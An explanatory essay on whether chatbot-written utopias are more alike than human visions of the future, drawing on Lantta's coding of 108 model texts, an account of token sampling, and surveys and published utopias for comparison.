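# How alike AI-generated utopias are, compared with human visions of the future

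## Utopias, images of the future, and how a model comes to write one

A utopia is a description of a society much better than the present one. People have written utopias for centuries, as novels, political programmes and founding rules for experimental communities. Since late 2022, anyone with access to a chatbot has been able to get one with a one-sentence request. Chatbots run on language models, which are programs that produce text by predicting one word after another. A common complaint is that the utopias they write are all much the same, with material abundance, clean energy, a guaranteed income, and citizens who calmly agree with their experts.

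Few researchers have checked whether AI-generated utopias are alike. Lantta's (2025) master's thesis in the study of religion, *ChatGPT, describe the future in 2050*, examined 108 model-written futures. Most of the other relevant evidence comes from experiments in which models answered open-ended questions about something else. If a thousand people described a good society, a fair number would probably ask for peace, health and enough to eat, so similarity among the models' answers means little until it is compared with similarity among people's.

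### What counts as a utopia

The word "utopia" comes from Thomas More's *Utopia* (1516), which described an imaginary island and its customs. The name is Greek for "no place", with a pun on "good place". *A Short History of Utopian Studies* (Fitting, 2009) sets out definitions by Lyman Tower Sargent, a bibliographer of utopian literature, that separate the two meanings. Sargent defines a utopia as any non-existent society described in considerable detail, whether good or bad. He defines a "eutopia" as one that the author wanted a reader of the day to see as "considerably better than the society in which that reader lived". Everyday English uses "utopia" only for the good kind, which is the sense meant in the complaint about chatbots.

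Sargent's definition requires the society to be better rather than perfect, and leaves open whether anyone could ever build such a society. It also depends on the author's intention, which is awkward when a model wrote the text. A practical solution is to count a text as a utopia if it presents its society as much better than ours.

Other definitions have different requirements. The literary scholar Darko Suvin, whom Fitting also quotes, requires institutions, norms and personal relationships to follow "a more perfect principle" than those of the author's own community. In *Artificial Utopia*, Oswald (2025) similarly expects the improvement to come from reinventing how government and the economy work. A society with today's institutions but cleaner power stations and better hospitals would hardly qualify by that standard, and some of what chatbots write might not either.

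Psychologists tend to define utopian thinking without specifying what the utopia contains. In *Utopianism and Politics*, Fernando, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) treat it as imagining an ideal or best possible society. They leave the content open because of a problem with some earlier experiments, which gave participants a ready-made utopia that was green and socially diverse. Participants with more conservative attitudes scored lower, but the results cannot show whether they disliked utopias in general or only that one. Studies of models face the same problem, because a prompt that mentions sustainability supplies part of the utopia's content.

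The literary theorist Fredric Jameson thinks utopias are useful because they make readers notice how confined their own imaginations are, and that it is a mistake to read them as pictures of happy worlds. On this reading, a list of a utopia's features misses most of the point. Anyone counting what visions have in common has to assume the plainer reading, in which the features matter.

### Images of the future, and why people study them

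Futures studies, the academic field that examines how people think about the future, uses the broader term "image of the future", which the sociologists Wendell Bell and James Mau defined in 1971 as "an expectation about the state of things to come at some future time". The term covers gloomy forecasts for 2050 as well as utopias set in the future, but it excludes More's island, which was supposed to exist in More's own day. "Expectation" is a little narrow, since in practice researchers also include futures that people hope for but do not expect.

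Lantta extends the term to texts from language models, but cautions that the models hold no values or beliefs. Each answer is a single text, like one person's vision, but the model learned to produce it from the writing of enormous numbers of people. Lantta places such texts between private and shared images and says that the theory still needs work.

Futurists usually sort these images by whether they show a possible, probable or preferable future. Voros (2017) traces this split in *The Futures Cone, use and history* and adds finer categories of his own.

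A possible future is one that could happen, even if it might require knowledge that nobody has yet. Voros's example is a world with warp drive. A probable future is one that is likely, usually because current trends point that way, such as a 2050 in which a larger share of the world's people are over 65. A preferable future is one that somebody thinks ought to happen, such as a 2050 in which nobody goes hungry.

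Calling a future preferable, the last of these classes, is a judgement about values, whereas calling it probable is mostly a judgement about facts. Voros therefore lets preferable futures fall into any of his other classes. One person may want exactly what present trends will produce, while another may want something most people consider ridiculous. All these labels reflect what people think now and can change, as they did for the Moon landing, which was considered preposterous and later likely before it happened.

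Lantta's three prompts differed only in whether they requested "a possible future", "a probable future" or "a preferable future" in 2050. If a prompt simply requests a description of the future, solar panels on every roof could be a forecast or a wish. If researchers ask people what they expect and ask a model what would be good, some of the difference between the answers will come from the difference in the questions.

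The classic reason to care whether visions of the future are all alike is that images of the future help to bring futures about. Fred Polak, who made the term central in *The Image of the Future* in the 1950s, held that the ability to picture something wholly different from the present drives history. In Polak's view, as Boulding describes it in *Why Imagine The Future?*, images inspire intentions, and people and whole nations move towards what they have imagined through their daily choices. Polak went further and tied the rise and decline of cultures to the health of their images. That claim is hard to test, because a flourishing society may simply have more cheerful thoughts about its future.

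Experiments offer firmer support for a much smaller claim. In *Functions of Utopia* (Fernando, Burden and colleagues, 2018), prompting people to think about an ideal society raised their intentions to criticise and change their own. Later work suggests that the effect depends on which ideal society people imagine. In *Greens or Space Invaders*, Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues asked online participants to imagine and write about life in one of two cities. One ran on clean energy, looked after its wildlife and had "just enough to share". The other had robots, immense energy supplies and wealth for everybody. A control group described an ordinary day.

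In the first of their two experiments, with 124 people, the three groups did not differ on average in their wish to change society. But among those who imagined the green city, people who liked it more also wanted change more and were more likely to give part of a one-dollar bonus to an environmental charity. Liking the high-tech city was not linked to either. The psychologists considered this experiment somewhat too small. In the second, with 288 participants, the green group reported stronger intentions to act for the environment than either of the other groups. Participants also thought ordinary people could do more to bring about the green city than the high-tech one.

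Asking people about environmental action right after an environmental vision biases the results somewhat, and apart from the donations, the results are statements of intent collected minutes after a writing task. Still, if a vision's content affects what people feel moved to do, it matters which visions circulate and how many. Lantta expects chatbots to increasingly shape people's ideas about the future, and notes that companies already use tools built on language models for corporate foresight. Nobody in the experiments above read a utopia written by a model, so it remains an inference that monotonous chatbots would narrow the range of human aims.

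### How a language model writes one

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A 500-word utopia takes several hundred such draws.

Suppose the text so far reads "In the best possible 2050, most electricity comes from", and the model gives a probability of 60% to "sunlight", 20% to "wind", 15% to "fusion" and 5% to "rivers" (these numbers are invented). Out of a hundred runs, about sixty will continue with "sunlight" and about five with "rivers". The chosen word affects everything after it, because it becomes part of the text the model is continuing. A run that continues with "rivers" may go on to describe dams and fishing towns.

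This is why the same prompt can give different answers. Lantta warns that repeating a prompt can even produce contradictory answers. How much the answers differ depends partly on a setting called temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. At temperature T, each probability p becomes p^(1/T), and the software rescales the results to add up to 100%. At a temperature of 1, nothing changes. At 0.5, sunlight in the example rises from 60% to about 85% and rivers fall below 1%. At 2, sunlight drops to about 42% and rivers rise to 12%. If the software skips the draw and always takes the most likely token, the same prompt should return the same text every time.

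Random variation in wording doesn't guarantee variety in ideas, though. If a model's most likely token has a 90% probability at each of 500 steps, the chance that a run picks the most likely token every time is 0.9 to the power of 500, or roughly one in 10^23. Even a model this predictable will therefore almost never write the same long answer twice, word for word. Two answers can still both describe a solar-powered city with a guaranteed income, because there are countless ways to phrase that, and the model may spread nearly all of its probability over those phrasings.

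The probabilities come from training, which has two broad stages. The first uses a very large collection of text to produce a base model, which has learned only to continue text. Given a question, it may continue with an answer or with more questions. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant by training it further on examples of good replies and often on human ratings. This makes the kinds of answer that raters prefer more probable and other kinds less probable.

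### Four claims that sound like one

The claim that AI utopias are all the same can mean at least four things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

Similarity among AI-generated utopias can mean that one model keeps giving similar answers to the same question, which is called intra-model repetition. Lantta found early on that repeating an identical prompt produced answers too similar to be useful, and changed the procedure to allow follow-up requests.

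It can also mean that different models give similar answers, which is called inter-model homogeneity. If one model always described garden cities and another always described colonies in orbit, each would be repetitive, but their visions would have nothing in common. Conversely, two models could each produce the same twenty visions in the same proportions. Neither would repeat itself much, but switching from one to the other would not give a user any new visions.

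Testing the claim that model answers vary less than human ones requires a human baseline, which is a set of people's answers to the same question, and a decision about what to compare it with. For the worry about influence, the right comparison is between a hundred answers from one model and one answer each from a hundred people, because a hundred people who might each have written something of their own are instead each reading one answer from the same model. This may look unfair, since one person asked for a utopia a hundred times would also start repeating themselves fairly soon. Even if the model's answers were quite repetitive, they could still vary as much as people's if people turned out to want much the same things.

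The last claim is that the content of model answers leans towards particular things, such as technology over tradition. This is different from a lack of variety. For example, suppose two models each write four visions, and we compare whether the good life in them comes from machines or from the land.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Vision 1 | A colony in orbit under a guild of engineers | A town with a robot clinic, a shared orchard and a weekly assembly |
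| Vision 2 | A seabed city of hermits whose machines do all the work | A village with a robot clinic, a common orchard and a monthly assembly |
| Vision 3 | A kingdom of huge families with robot servants | A suburb with a robot clinic, a public orchard and a weekly assembly |
| Vision 4 | A nomadic people in self-driving houses, with no government | A small city with a robot clinic, many orchards and a yearly assembly |

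Model A's four visions are skewed, because machines provide for people in all of them, but they differ on government, family and where people live. Model B's four visions are balanced, because each gives equal space to the clinic and the orchard, but they are all essentially the same.

The separation is not perfect, because a lean reduces variety on its own theme, and Model A has none left on the question of machines or land. A lean also has to be measured against a standard. This could be an even split or the preferences of actual people, and the two can give different results. If nine people in ten would choose the machines, Model B is the one that departs from what people want. Someone who asked Model B only once, as many users would, would get a reasonable answer and could not tell that the next person got the same one.

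## What language models write when asked for a good future

The 108 texts in Lantta's thesis are the closest thing to a record of what people get when they ask a chatbot for a good future. Lantta chose the categories to study what place chatbots give to religion, so the collection is decent evidence on some recurring themes but poor evidence on others that feature in the usual complaint about AI utopias, such as clean energy and a guaranteed income.

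### How Lantta collected the texts

On 22 January 2025, Lantta gave the three requests, such as "Describe a preferable future in 2050", to three chatbots. They were ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), from the American company OpenAI; Gemini (1.5 Pro), from Google; and Deepseek (v3), from the Chinese company of the same name. These were the companies' newest general-purpose models at the time. Lantta kept the requests short so that extra wording wouldn't suggest what the answers should contain.

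Lantta held three conversations for each pairing of chatbot and request. After the first answer in each conversation, Lantta asked three times for "another" future of the same kind. This produced 27 first answers and 81 follow-ups, with 36 texts from each chatbot and 36 for each kind of future.

Lantta added the follow-ups because identical requests had produced answers that were too similar, and it seemed unfair to handicap the chatbots and then call them homogeneous. This was sensible for a study of religion, but it makes the collection more varied than what a hundred people would get by each asking once. The models wrote their follow-up answers with their earlier answers already in the conversation and an instruction to produce something else. Only nine of the 36 preferable futures are first answers, which are all that someone who asks once would see.

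It is hard to tell how much variety the follow-ups added, because Lantta did not measure how similar the discarded answers were. Lantta also did not compare them with a baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), which re-examines a study of repetitive models, describes that comparison as essential to any such claim.

The thesis contains a hint that the follow-ups mattered. In the chapters that analyse the texts, Lantta quotes from 31 of them, and all 31 are follow-ups, although a random pick would have included about eight first answers. The quotations illustrate religion and related matters, so the first answers may have had less of that to quote. Still, two of the most colourful passages come from fourth answers, late in a conversation. One describes a worldwide network that lets people "talk" to trees, and the other an encounter with aliens that changes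 human values. Lantta does not give theme counts for each position in the conversation, which would show whether the first answers were narrower.

Most of the texts are bulleted lists under broad headings, about 200 to 800 words long, and nearly all have a category for health and well-being. A few are ordinary prose. Deepseek twice copied its previous text when asked for another future. Lantta kept both copies in the collection because they were part of how the chatbot behaved.

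### Six themes and how often they occur

Lantta read the texts for mentions of religion and of what some scholars call the "secular sacred", meaning things that people hold supremely important without necessarily believing in a god, such as freedom or justice. Lantta grouped the recurring elements into six themes, drew up a list of keywords for each, and marked each theme as present or absent in every text. A single brief mention was enough, but unfavourable mentions did not count, so a future in which traditional cultures die out was not marked for tradition.

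| Theme | Typical mentions | All 108 texts | 36 preferable futures | 36 probable futures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital humanism | Ethical technology, moderate use of devices | 87 (81%) | 30 (83%) | 31 (86%) |
| Secular humanism | Purpose, personal growth, human connection | 69 (64%) | 30 (83%) | 18 (50%) |
| Transhumanism | Longer lives, enhanced bodies, space settlements | 67 (62%) | 18 (50%) | 24 (67%) |
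| Holistic spirituality | Mindfulness, meditation, holistic health | 48 (44%) | 23 (64%) | 11 (31%) |
| Ecospirituality | Harmony with nature, care for the planet | 38 (35%) | 22 (61%) | 5 (14%) |
| Traditional culture and religion | Heritage, traditional practices | 38 (35%) | 17 (47%) | 12 (33%) |
| Total occurrences | | 347 | 140 | 101 |

Lantta had not expected to find digital humanism, the idea that technology should serve people, but searches for words like "ethical" kept turning up phrases about the ethical use of technology. In a typical example from Deepseek, strict ethical rules ensure that AI works in humanity's interest. Most such mentions are asides in texts that are otherwise enthusiastic about technology, and Lantta suggests that they may just be there to balance the answers. Digital humanism's score of 87 out of 108 therefore does not mean that the models described societies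 wary of machines.

Secular humanism covers purpose, growth and connection without reference to religion. Lantta kept the definition narrow because every text contains some element of secular humanism in the broad sense, so these percentages depend heavily on how narrowly the coder defines each theme. Transhumanism is the wish to use technology to go beyond ordinary human limits. Settling space was clearly its most common form. Superintelligent machines appear in very few texts.

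Holistic spirituality means practices that treat body, mind and spirit together, such as yoga. "Mindfulness" is by far the most common word in this category. Ecospirituality means treating nature as sacred in some way. Mentions of traditional culture and religion are short and approving, and they usually pair tradition with something modern, such as ancient wisdom and science guiding decisions together.

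Asking for a preferable future instead of a probable one raised the average number of themes per future from 2.8 to about 3.9, with most of the increase coming from nature, spirituality and human purpose. Ecospirituality appears in 22 of the preferable futures and only five of the probable ones, while transhumanism falls from 24 to 18. Lantta still found plenty of faith in technology in the preferable futures, but it concerned health and the environment more than enhanced bodies or Mars.

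Lantta calculates that differences this large between the totals for the three kinds of future would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. The calculation treats the 347 theme occurrences as independent, but they are not, because eleven texts contain all six themes and texts within a conversation influence one another. The true uncertainty is therefore larger, although a gap of 22 to five is unlikely to be luck.

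Some themes also tend to appear together. Of the 38 texts with ecospirituality, 32 also have holistic spirituality. Transhumanism appears in 17 of those 38 (45%), compared with 50 of the 70 texts without ecospirituality (71%). The models thus seem to draw on at least two kinds of future, one that leans towards enhancement and space travel and another that leans towards nature and inner life. Lantta warns against overstating the contrast, since many texts contain both.

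The three chatbots also differed from one another. ChatGPT's texts contain 139 theme occurrences, Deepseek's 130 and Gemini's 78. Gemini's texts were shorter, at 200 to 500 words, but length cannot explain the whole pattern. Transhumanism appears in 21 of Gemini's texts and 20 of Deepseek's, whereas tradition appears in one of Gemini's, 15 of Deepseek's and 22 of ChatGPT's. Lantta nevertheless considers the chatbots' ideas about the future "overall extremely similar", which is compatible with these differences if the models draw on the same themes in different proportions.

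Lantta grants that the texts look varied at first and differ a good deal in their details, but argues that they are similar underneath because the relevant material fitted into the six themes "almost too well". This is weak evidence because the themes came from what recurred in these same texts, which made a good fit likely from the start. The same procedure would probably reduce a hundred human essays to a handful of themes as well. Lantta had no human essays to try it on, and accepts that people's ideas about the future are not necessarily more diverse.

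The counts have other limits. Because Lantta designed the categories to find religion and related ideas, two texts can score identically even if one describes a monarchy and the other a federation of communes. Lantta also did all the coding, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have disagreed. The figures describe three models from early 2025, all of which the companies have since replaced.

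### Optimism, pluralism and three mentions of religion

Practically all the texts express optimism about technology, which plays a part in almost every aspect of the futures described, and praise cultural diversity. Lantta did not count either feature, so the evidence for both is one reader's impression from a careful reading of all 108 texts.

The optimism extends beyond the preferable futures. Lantta describes the vast majority of the texts as very hopeful, sometimes excessively so, and thinks most people would find most of these futures desirable. The few bleak scenarios appear more often among the probable futures, but overall the preferable futures are not that different from the rest. Someone who asks a chatbot only what could happen by 2050 may still get a description of something close to a utopia.

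Some of these optimistic texts leave out well-known worries. In one of Gemini's preferable futures, people upload their minds and go on "living" in virtual worlds after death. Lantta points out that present-day discussion of such technology is mostly about its risks, such as harm to the way people grieve, and that the texts mention none of them.

The texts praise diversity in oddly vague terms. In one ChatGPT text, all kinds of cultural, religious and philosophical traditions flourish side by side, yet no text in the collection names a real religious movement. Several texts recommend combining modern medicine with ancient or traditional practices, but Lantta found no mention of an actual Chinese medical tradition, even in the texts from Deepseek.

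The word "religion", or a related word like "religious", appears in three of the 108 texts. One, a probable future from ChatGPT, has the heading "Religion and Science", under which spirituality adapts to new technology. Another is the ChatGPT text about flourishing traditions. In the third, from Deepseek, virtual reality lets people experience life from other points of view, which improves understanding across cultures, religions and ideologies. None of the three passages describes what people believe or how they worship.

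Lantta takes this as a sign of secular, Western bias, since large populations are forecast to remain religious for decades. Lantta compares the chatbots' texts with British media from the late 2000s, where Kim Knott, Elizabeth Poole and Teemu Taira found that conventional religion made up 56% of references to religion and the secular sacred. In the chatbots' texts, traditional culture and religion make up 11% of theme occurrences. The comparison is rough, because Lantta defined the secular sacred more broadly, and because news about the present mentions churches more often than a sketch of 2050 does.

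In early trials, Lantta asked the chatbots directly about the future of religion, and they produced lists of religious trends. But the collection shows that an open question does not prompt such material.

An earlier experiment suggests that a model may leave out religion even when the prompt refers to it. Sarah Cooney's 2023 workshop paper *Imagining LIMITS: Can ChatGPT radically re-imagine a new world?*, which Lantta summarises, tested ChatGPT with six prompts about describing a different world. Two drew explicitly on Catholic thought about nature. One prompt named Pope Francis and used the term "encyclical" (a papal letter), but the response "did not engage at all with religion or spirituality", which greatly surprised Cooney. Six prompts to one early chatbot cannot show how common this was, but the result matches Lantta's finding that models readily write about harmony with nature while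 avoiding openly religious language.

### Abundance

Lantta's coding has no theme for material abundance, and the quoted passages seldom describe people owning more things, more often describing people who care less about them. In a preferable future from Gemini, people find meaning "beyond material possessions". In a possible future from ChatGPT, relationships and contributions to the community have replaced wealth as the measure of success. In one of Deepseek's preferable futures, people live simply, most eat a plant-based diet, factory farming no longer exists, and governments and businesses pursue more than profit.

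These passages are compatible with the complaint about abundance, since people can more easily stop worrying about possessions once everyone has enough. Lantta also notes that when people in the texts do more meaningful work, or less work, new technology is often the reason. Abundance may therefore be an unstated assumption, with machines producing goods while people pursue personal growth. But this is an interpretation of passages that Lantta picked for other reasons, and Deepseek's simple life could just as well be a modest one. It sounds closer to the green city with "just enough to share" in the experiments by Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues than to their high-tech city with wealth for everybody.

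Some texts in the collection describe scarcity. In a possible future from Deepseek, the rich buy treatments that make them cleverer, healthier and longer-lived, while most people make do with outdated medicine. Lantta found that transhumanist technologies, including space travel, were often available only to the rich. To establish how often chatbots promise plenty for all, someone would have to code the texts for it, distinguishing "everyone has a great deal" from "everyone has enough".

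### Clean energy

Concern for the environment is much better documented than clean energy. Ecospirituality appears in 61% of the preferable futures, but a text counts towards this theme only if it expresses an attitude towards nature, such as care for the planet or a wish to live in harmony with it, whether or not it mentions clean energy. Lantta did not count references to solar, wind or any other source of power, and none of the quoted passages contains one.

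Two findings indirectly suggest that the preferable futures include clean power. Much of their technological optimism concerned the environment. Lantta also noticed that environmental activists hardly ever appear, and reasons that they would be unnecessary in a world where technology has already solved climate change. If so, the texts must contain a good deal of green technology, and clean power is the most obvious kind.

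Chatbots and image generators seem to produce green futures in response to other requests as well. In *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025), researchers asked the image generator DALL-E for pictures of Iranian girls in front of their school in 2040. The pictures included eco-friendly buildings, drones and holographic tablets. In *Response to the LLM discussion on Investigating Possible Futures* (2025), the anthropologist Pink comments on a conversation between several chatbots about how AI could help researchers understand life in 2050. The problems the chatbots proposed to tackle were generally about sustainability.

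Neither example came from a request for a good future, and neither includes a count, so the claim that most chatbot utopias run on clean energy is still a plausible guess.

### A guaranteed income

The claim about a guaranteed income has the least evidence. Lantta had no category for it, and none of the quoted passages mentions one. The nearest keyword is "purpose-driven work", which falls under secular humanism.

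The thesis does document a change in people's relationship to work, with more meaningful jobs in some texts and less work in others. People's needs could then be met by a regular payment to everyone, higher wages for shorter hours, free public services, or a share in the profits of automated firms. It is unclear from Lantta's summaries which of these the models described, or whether they addressed how people would support themselves at all.

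This would be fairly easy to check by coding the same 108 texts again for how people get their money. Ownership of the machines would be worth coding separately, because two futures with a guaranteed income can still be very different societies if a few companies own everything in one and the public does in the other.

### Agreement, and who leads it

The complaint about calm, expert-led agreement combines two claims about AI-written utopias, that the people in them agree with one another and that experts are in charge.

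The passages Lantta quotes from eleven of the preferable futures fit the claim about agreement well. In them, people work together, feel connected and let compassion and the common good guide their decisions, and nobody disagrees. The disputes in the collection appear in probable futures, where people debate the ethics of enhanced humans, and in a possible future, where a movement of "neo-Luddites" rejects advanced technology. Lantta chose the passages for other purposes, so the preferable futures may contain arguments that she didn't quote.

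The word "preferable" partly explains this harmony, because few people would list quarrels among the things they want. But a good society could also have good ways to disagree, such as rival parties, strikes or independent courts, and the passages mention none. They also leave out how the society came about. Lantta found that, apart from the text with the aliens, the models mostly gave no clear explanation of how people's values had changed. Politically active religious groups and the environmental campaigners are practically absent, and large changes happen without anyone having to persuade opponents.

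The pictures of Iranian schoolgirls have a similar gap, showing new technology but social and political circumstances much like today's. *Aspirational Affordances of AI* contrasts these images with what Iranian schoolgirls currently aspire to, and warns that repeated exposure to such images could discourage people from believing that anything else is attainable. The scenes would not count as utopian under Suvin's definition, which requires better institutions and relationships. However, the request was for a school in the future, not a better society, and the evidence consists of sample images.

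Language models produce harmony in other kinds of writing too. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) compares conversations simulated by models with conversations between people. The simulated ones were biased towards coherence, harmony and considerate behaviour, and their speakers' remarks were more alike. The paper suggests that the models simulate how people wish to behave rather than how they do. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) reports that fiction by gpt-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, was strongly nostalgic, with no drive to conquer or destroy other groups.

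This makes it more plausible that the calm in Lantta's passages is typical of the models, but only by analogy, because a polite conversation is not the same as a society without political conflict. Describing how people wish they behaved is also arguably correct in a utopia, though not in a simulation of real people.

The evidence that experts are in charge is weaker. In the passages that Lantta quotes, decisions follow "ethical frameworks", or science and ancient wisdom together, sometimes with help from AI. No committee of experts appears in these passages, and they don't specify who wrote the frameworks or who decides when science and wisdom disagree.

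Experts do appear in the conversation that Pink examined. The chatbot Grok suggested that specialists in sociology, anthropology and ethics, along with local community leaders, help develop and check the AI. Gemini listed expert validation among its safeguards. But Pink had asked about research methods, so experts were bound to come up. The chatbots' proposals also didn't amount to rule by experts, because they included opinion polls, games and crowdsourcing to involve ordinary people.

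Pink criticizes the chatbots for paying too little attention to power. For example, in discussing conflicts between oil-dependent communities and climate rules, Grok suggested moving the parties from a "win-lose" view to one of "co-evolution". Pink considers it perhaps naive to assume that anyone can handle such entrenched conflicts. The chatbots also did not always specify who would use the knowledge that AI provides, so Pink had to infer that it would be decision-makers. It is hard to tell who holds power in either this conversation or Lantta's passages, so the description "expert-led" may partly reflect readers' own assumptions.

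## What people write when asked for a good society

Psychologists and futures researchers have collected many people's visions of the future, and some asked questions similar to Lantta's. Their findings suggest that people's ideas of a good society are less varied than one might expect, though they include some that chatbots seem to neglect.

### Four visions in four countries

*Profiles of an Ideal Society* (Fernando, Burden and colleagues, 2022) examined the utopias of ordinary people in Australia, China, the United Kingdom and the United States. Until then, psychologists knew little about what people in different cultures put into a utopia. Most of the samples converged on four visions, which the researchers call the Modern Green, Primitivist, Futurist and Religious utopias.

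In *Greens or Space Invaders*, Fernando and colleagues treated Green and Sci-Fi utopias as the two predominant types, a pair they derived from earlier research and theory. The four-country work also includes green and high-tech visions, and adds a religious one and a primitivist one. Primitivism usually means the belief that people would live better without modern technology.

Ordinary people's visions of harmony with nature apparently come in a modern version and a primitive one. The difference is serious, because a solar-powered city needs mines, factories and engineers, which a primitivist would presumably want to do without. Some theorists still place every such vision, from Greek myths about Arcadia to modern eco-cities, in a single tradition, which they see as united by sufficiency. Sufficiency means restraining one's wants and finding satisfaction in things other than goods.

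*Utopia and Ideology in Cultural Dynamics* describes utopian visions as common to many cultures but different in content from one to the next. The four-country results suggest that part of the difference is in how popular each vision is, since the same four types appeared across countries but in different proportions. This makes it harder to define a single human baseline. A sample of Americans, for example, would have the wrong mix of visions for judging what a chatbot tells people in China.

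People who want the same type of society may still disagree about much of it. Two people who both want a religious society may belong to different religions, and each might find the other's utopia unbearable. Because the convergence covers only a majority of the samples, the four profiles are also not a complete list of what people want.

Some people also think about ideal societies much more than others. In *Utopianism and Politics*, Fernando and colleagues analysed seven datasets collected in the United States and Australia between 2015 and 2023. In the American data, utopian thinking was somewhat more common at the liberal and conservative ends of the spectrum than in the centre. Chatbots will describe a utopia whether or not the person asking has ever cared about the subject, but a call for human volunteers could attract too many people with strong politics and make human visions look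 more varied than they are.

Several short answers in Scientific American's *What's Your Utopia?* show the variety within and between types. Danielle wants everyone to feel safe, so that no girl has to walk alone in fear and no child goes to bed hungry. Brendan would start with education, which he expects to eliminate war, disease, poverty and tyranny. Michael imagines a society with science, no religions and a perfect ethical code that everyone follows. If anyone broke the code, the rest of society would decide the punishment. Another respondent considers communism ideal but almost impossible to put into practice.

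A handful of answers in a magazine is too few to generalise from, but they do differ from the chatbots' texts. Danielle and Brendan each organise a whole society around one concern, whereas a typical chatbot text covers many topics. Michael's utopia also excludes something that other people treasure, so he and a believer could not both get what they want. The chatbots' societies, which honour every tradition, seem designed to offend neither of them.

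Michael's perfect code still resembles the "ethical frameworks" that guide decisions in the chatbots' texts. He doesn't explain who would write it or what would happen if people disagreed about its meaning. The harmony critics notice in AI-written utopias may therefore be partly a feature of short answers to a question about perfection, whether people or chatbots write them.

### What young people hope for and what they expect

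The closest human counterpart to Lantta's prompts is a survey of American students. In 2019, Kantenbacher, Miniard and colleagues used a paper questionnaire to ask 193 students aged 18 to 26 to describe the best, most likely and worst possible futures for the United States in either 2050 or 2100 (*Young adults face the future of the United States*, 2022). "Best" and "most likely" correspond roughly to Lantta's "preferable" and "probable", although the students wrote about one country and the chatbots about humanity as a whole.

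Environmental sustainability, technology and social dynamics (roughly, how people and groups treat one another) dominated the students' answers. Lantta finds the same subjects throughout the chatbots' texts. The students also often said that governance, technological development and individuals would decide how the future turns out. The chatbots tended to leave out how their societies came about, but Lantta had not asked them about this, whereas the students had answered separate questions on it.

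The details people write about are less predictable than the broad topics. Most students mentioned the environment in at least one of their three futures. But *The state of the environment is the top cue young adults use*, a poster by Kantenbacher, Miniard and colleagues about the same survey, reports that students brought up waste and recycling more often than climate change. Recording only whether each answer mentioned the environment would have missed this difference.

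*Inherited Futures* (2025), a smaller and more recent set of interviews, produced a different emphasis. The interviewers asked 11 members of Generation Z, aged roughly 15 to 28, and one parent of each what the United States would be like "if things in the years ahead go well". Ten of the 11 younger participants and five of the parents talked about economics. Seven of the 22 participants mentioned social dynamics, such as greater tolerance and unity, and seven mentioned health, especially affordable care. The younger group mentioned the environment only occasionally.

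This could mean that the cost of living has displaced the environment in young people's hopes since 2019. It could also come from the change of method, or from the participants, who were recruited through social media, professional networks and mailing lists. Eleven families are too few to tell. Still, these participants hope for a future in which they can pay their bills, while the people in the chatbots' good futures tend to have moved beyond material concerns.

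The interviews also contain disagreements that a count of themes would hide, because parents and children who both talked about the economy wanted different things. One parent wanted people to be free to obtain wealth, though perhaps not a thousand or a million times as much as the average person. That parent's child hoped people would do something more positive than "just, like, chasing money". In another family, the parent thought entrepreneurs would bring about the future if the government stayed out of the way, while the child hoped for new laws to reduce inflation.

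*The Reflections of Late-modern Transition in the Images of the Future* (Rubin, 2014) describes older Finnish research, conducted at 12 schools and other educational institutions in 1994 and 1995 as part of a project that combined two surveys with interviews. One 15-year-old boy wanted his future to include a good job, a family, a flat, a car, a dog and a summer cottage. In the world's future, environmental issues and war and peace mattered most to the young Finns, according to Lantta's summary of Rubin's doctoral thesis. Lantta also cites Kaboli and Tapio (2018), who built images of the future from ten in-depth interviews with Finnish students and found that the environment, technology and violence were important themes.

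The boy's list describes only a private life. He might well be content with today's institutions if they provided the cottage. People often give answers like this when researchers ask about "the future", and it is not obvious how to compare them with an essay about humanity in 2050. A chatbot has no private life to describe, so its answer to a vague question will almost always be about everybody.

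Young people are also much gloomier than the chatbots. Lantta reports that participants in both the American and the Finnish research were very pessimistic about the world's future, even though many expected their own lives to go well. Rubin found the same split among the pupils' teachers. In *Inherited Futures*, 17 of the 22 participants had more hope for their own lives than for the country. In the Harvard Institute of Politics' 51st *Harvard Youth Poll*, only 13% of Americans aged 18 to 29 said the country was headed in the right direction.

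Confidence in one's own future may be weakening too. Sitra's *What if young people lose faith in the future?* (2026), citing Finland's national Youth Barometer, reports that the share of young people optimistic about their own future has fallen by nearly 20 percentage points. Rubin's findings from pupils in the 1990s may therefore not reflect what young Finns would write today.

People asked for the best possible future will describe something good even if they are gloomy about what will really happen, so people and chatbots differ mainly in the futures they present as likely. Some of the chatbots' probable futures were bleak, which Lantta attributes to the models picking up people's lack of confidence in the future from human writing. But the chatbots' texts were still very hopeful overall, which is not how these students and pupils see the world.

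The difference is sharpest on work. New technology tends to improve work in the chatbots' texts, but respondents to the Harvard Institute of Politics poll expected AI to bring fewer opportunities, less job security and less meaning in their careers. The poll measured expectations, so respondents might still include meaningful, partly automated work in a utopia.

People's expectations also vary a lot between groups. In American University's survey of young Americans, *Hope Doubt and the Road Ahead*, 64% of Republicans thought the country's best years were probably ahead, compared with 41% of Democrats. The figure was 54% for those on a college track and 38% for those who were not. Respondents' greatest hopes for the country centred on opportunity, progress and equality, terms that supporters of either party could use.

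### Published utopias

Famous utopias seem to be a more demanding standard than student surveys. Their writers disagreed about almost everything, including who should own things, work and be in charge. Thomas More's island, as Big Think summarises it, has no private property and an equal distribution of goods. In the early nineteenth century, the French writer Charles Fourier planned communities of about 1,600 people whose members could keep unequal shares. William Morris, an English designer and socialist, described a future England without money in *News from Nowhere* (1890).

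| Author | Property | Work | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| More | Everything is held in common | Nearly everyone works six hours a day, and slaves do the dirtiest jobs | Groups of households elect magistrates, and the oldest man usually heads each household |
| Fourier | Members own shares and receive unequal returns | People follow their passions and change tasks every hour or two | Few people need orders, because they want to do what needs doing |
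| Morris | There is no money or private property | People work for pleasure, often at crafts or in the fields | There is no central government, and neighbours settle matters at meetings |

Published utopias like these are selected for originality in a way that survey answers are not. A chatbot's bulleted list about ethical technology and community looks tame beside such books, but the comparison is unfair, as it would be for the 193 students' answers. People have little reason to write a book about their ideal society if another author has already described it, and publishers have little reason to print one. Readers then forget most of the books that do appear.

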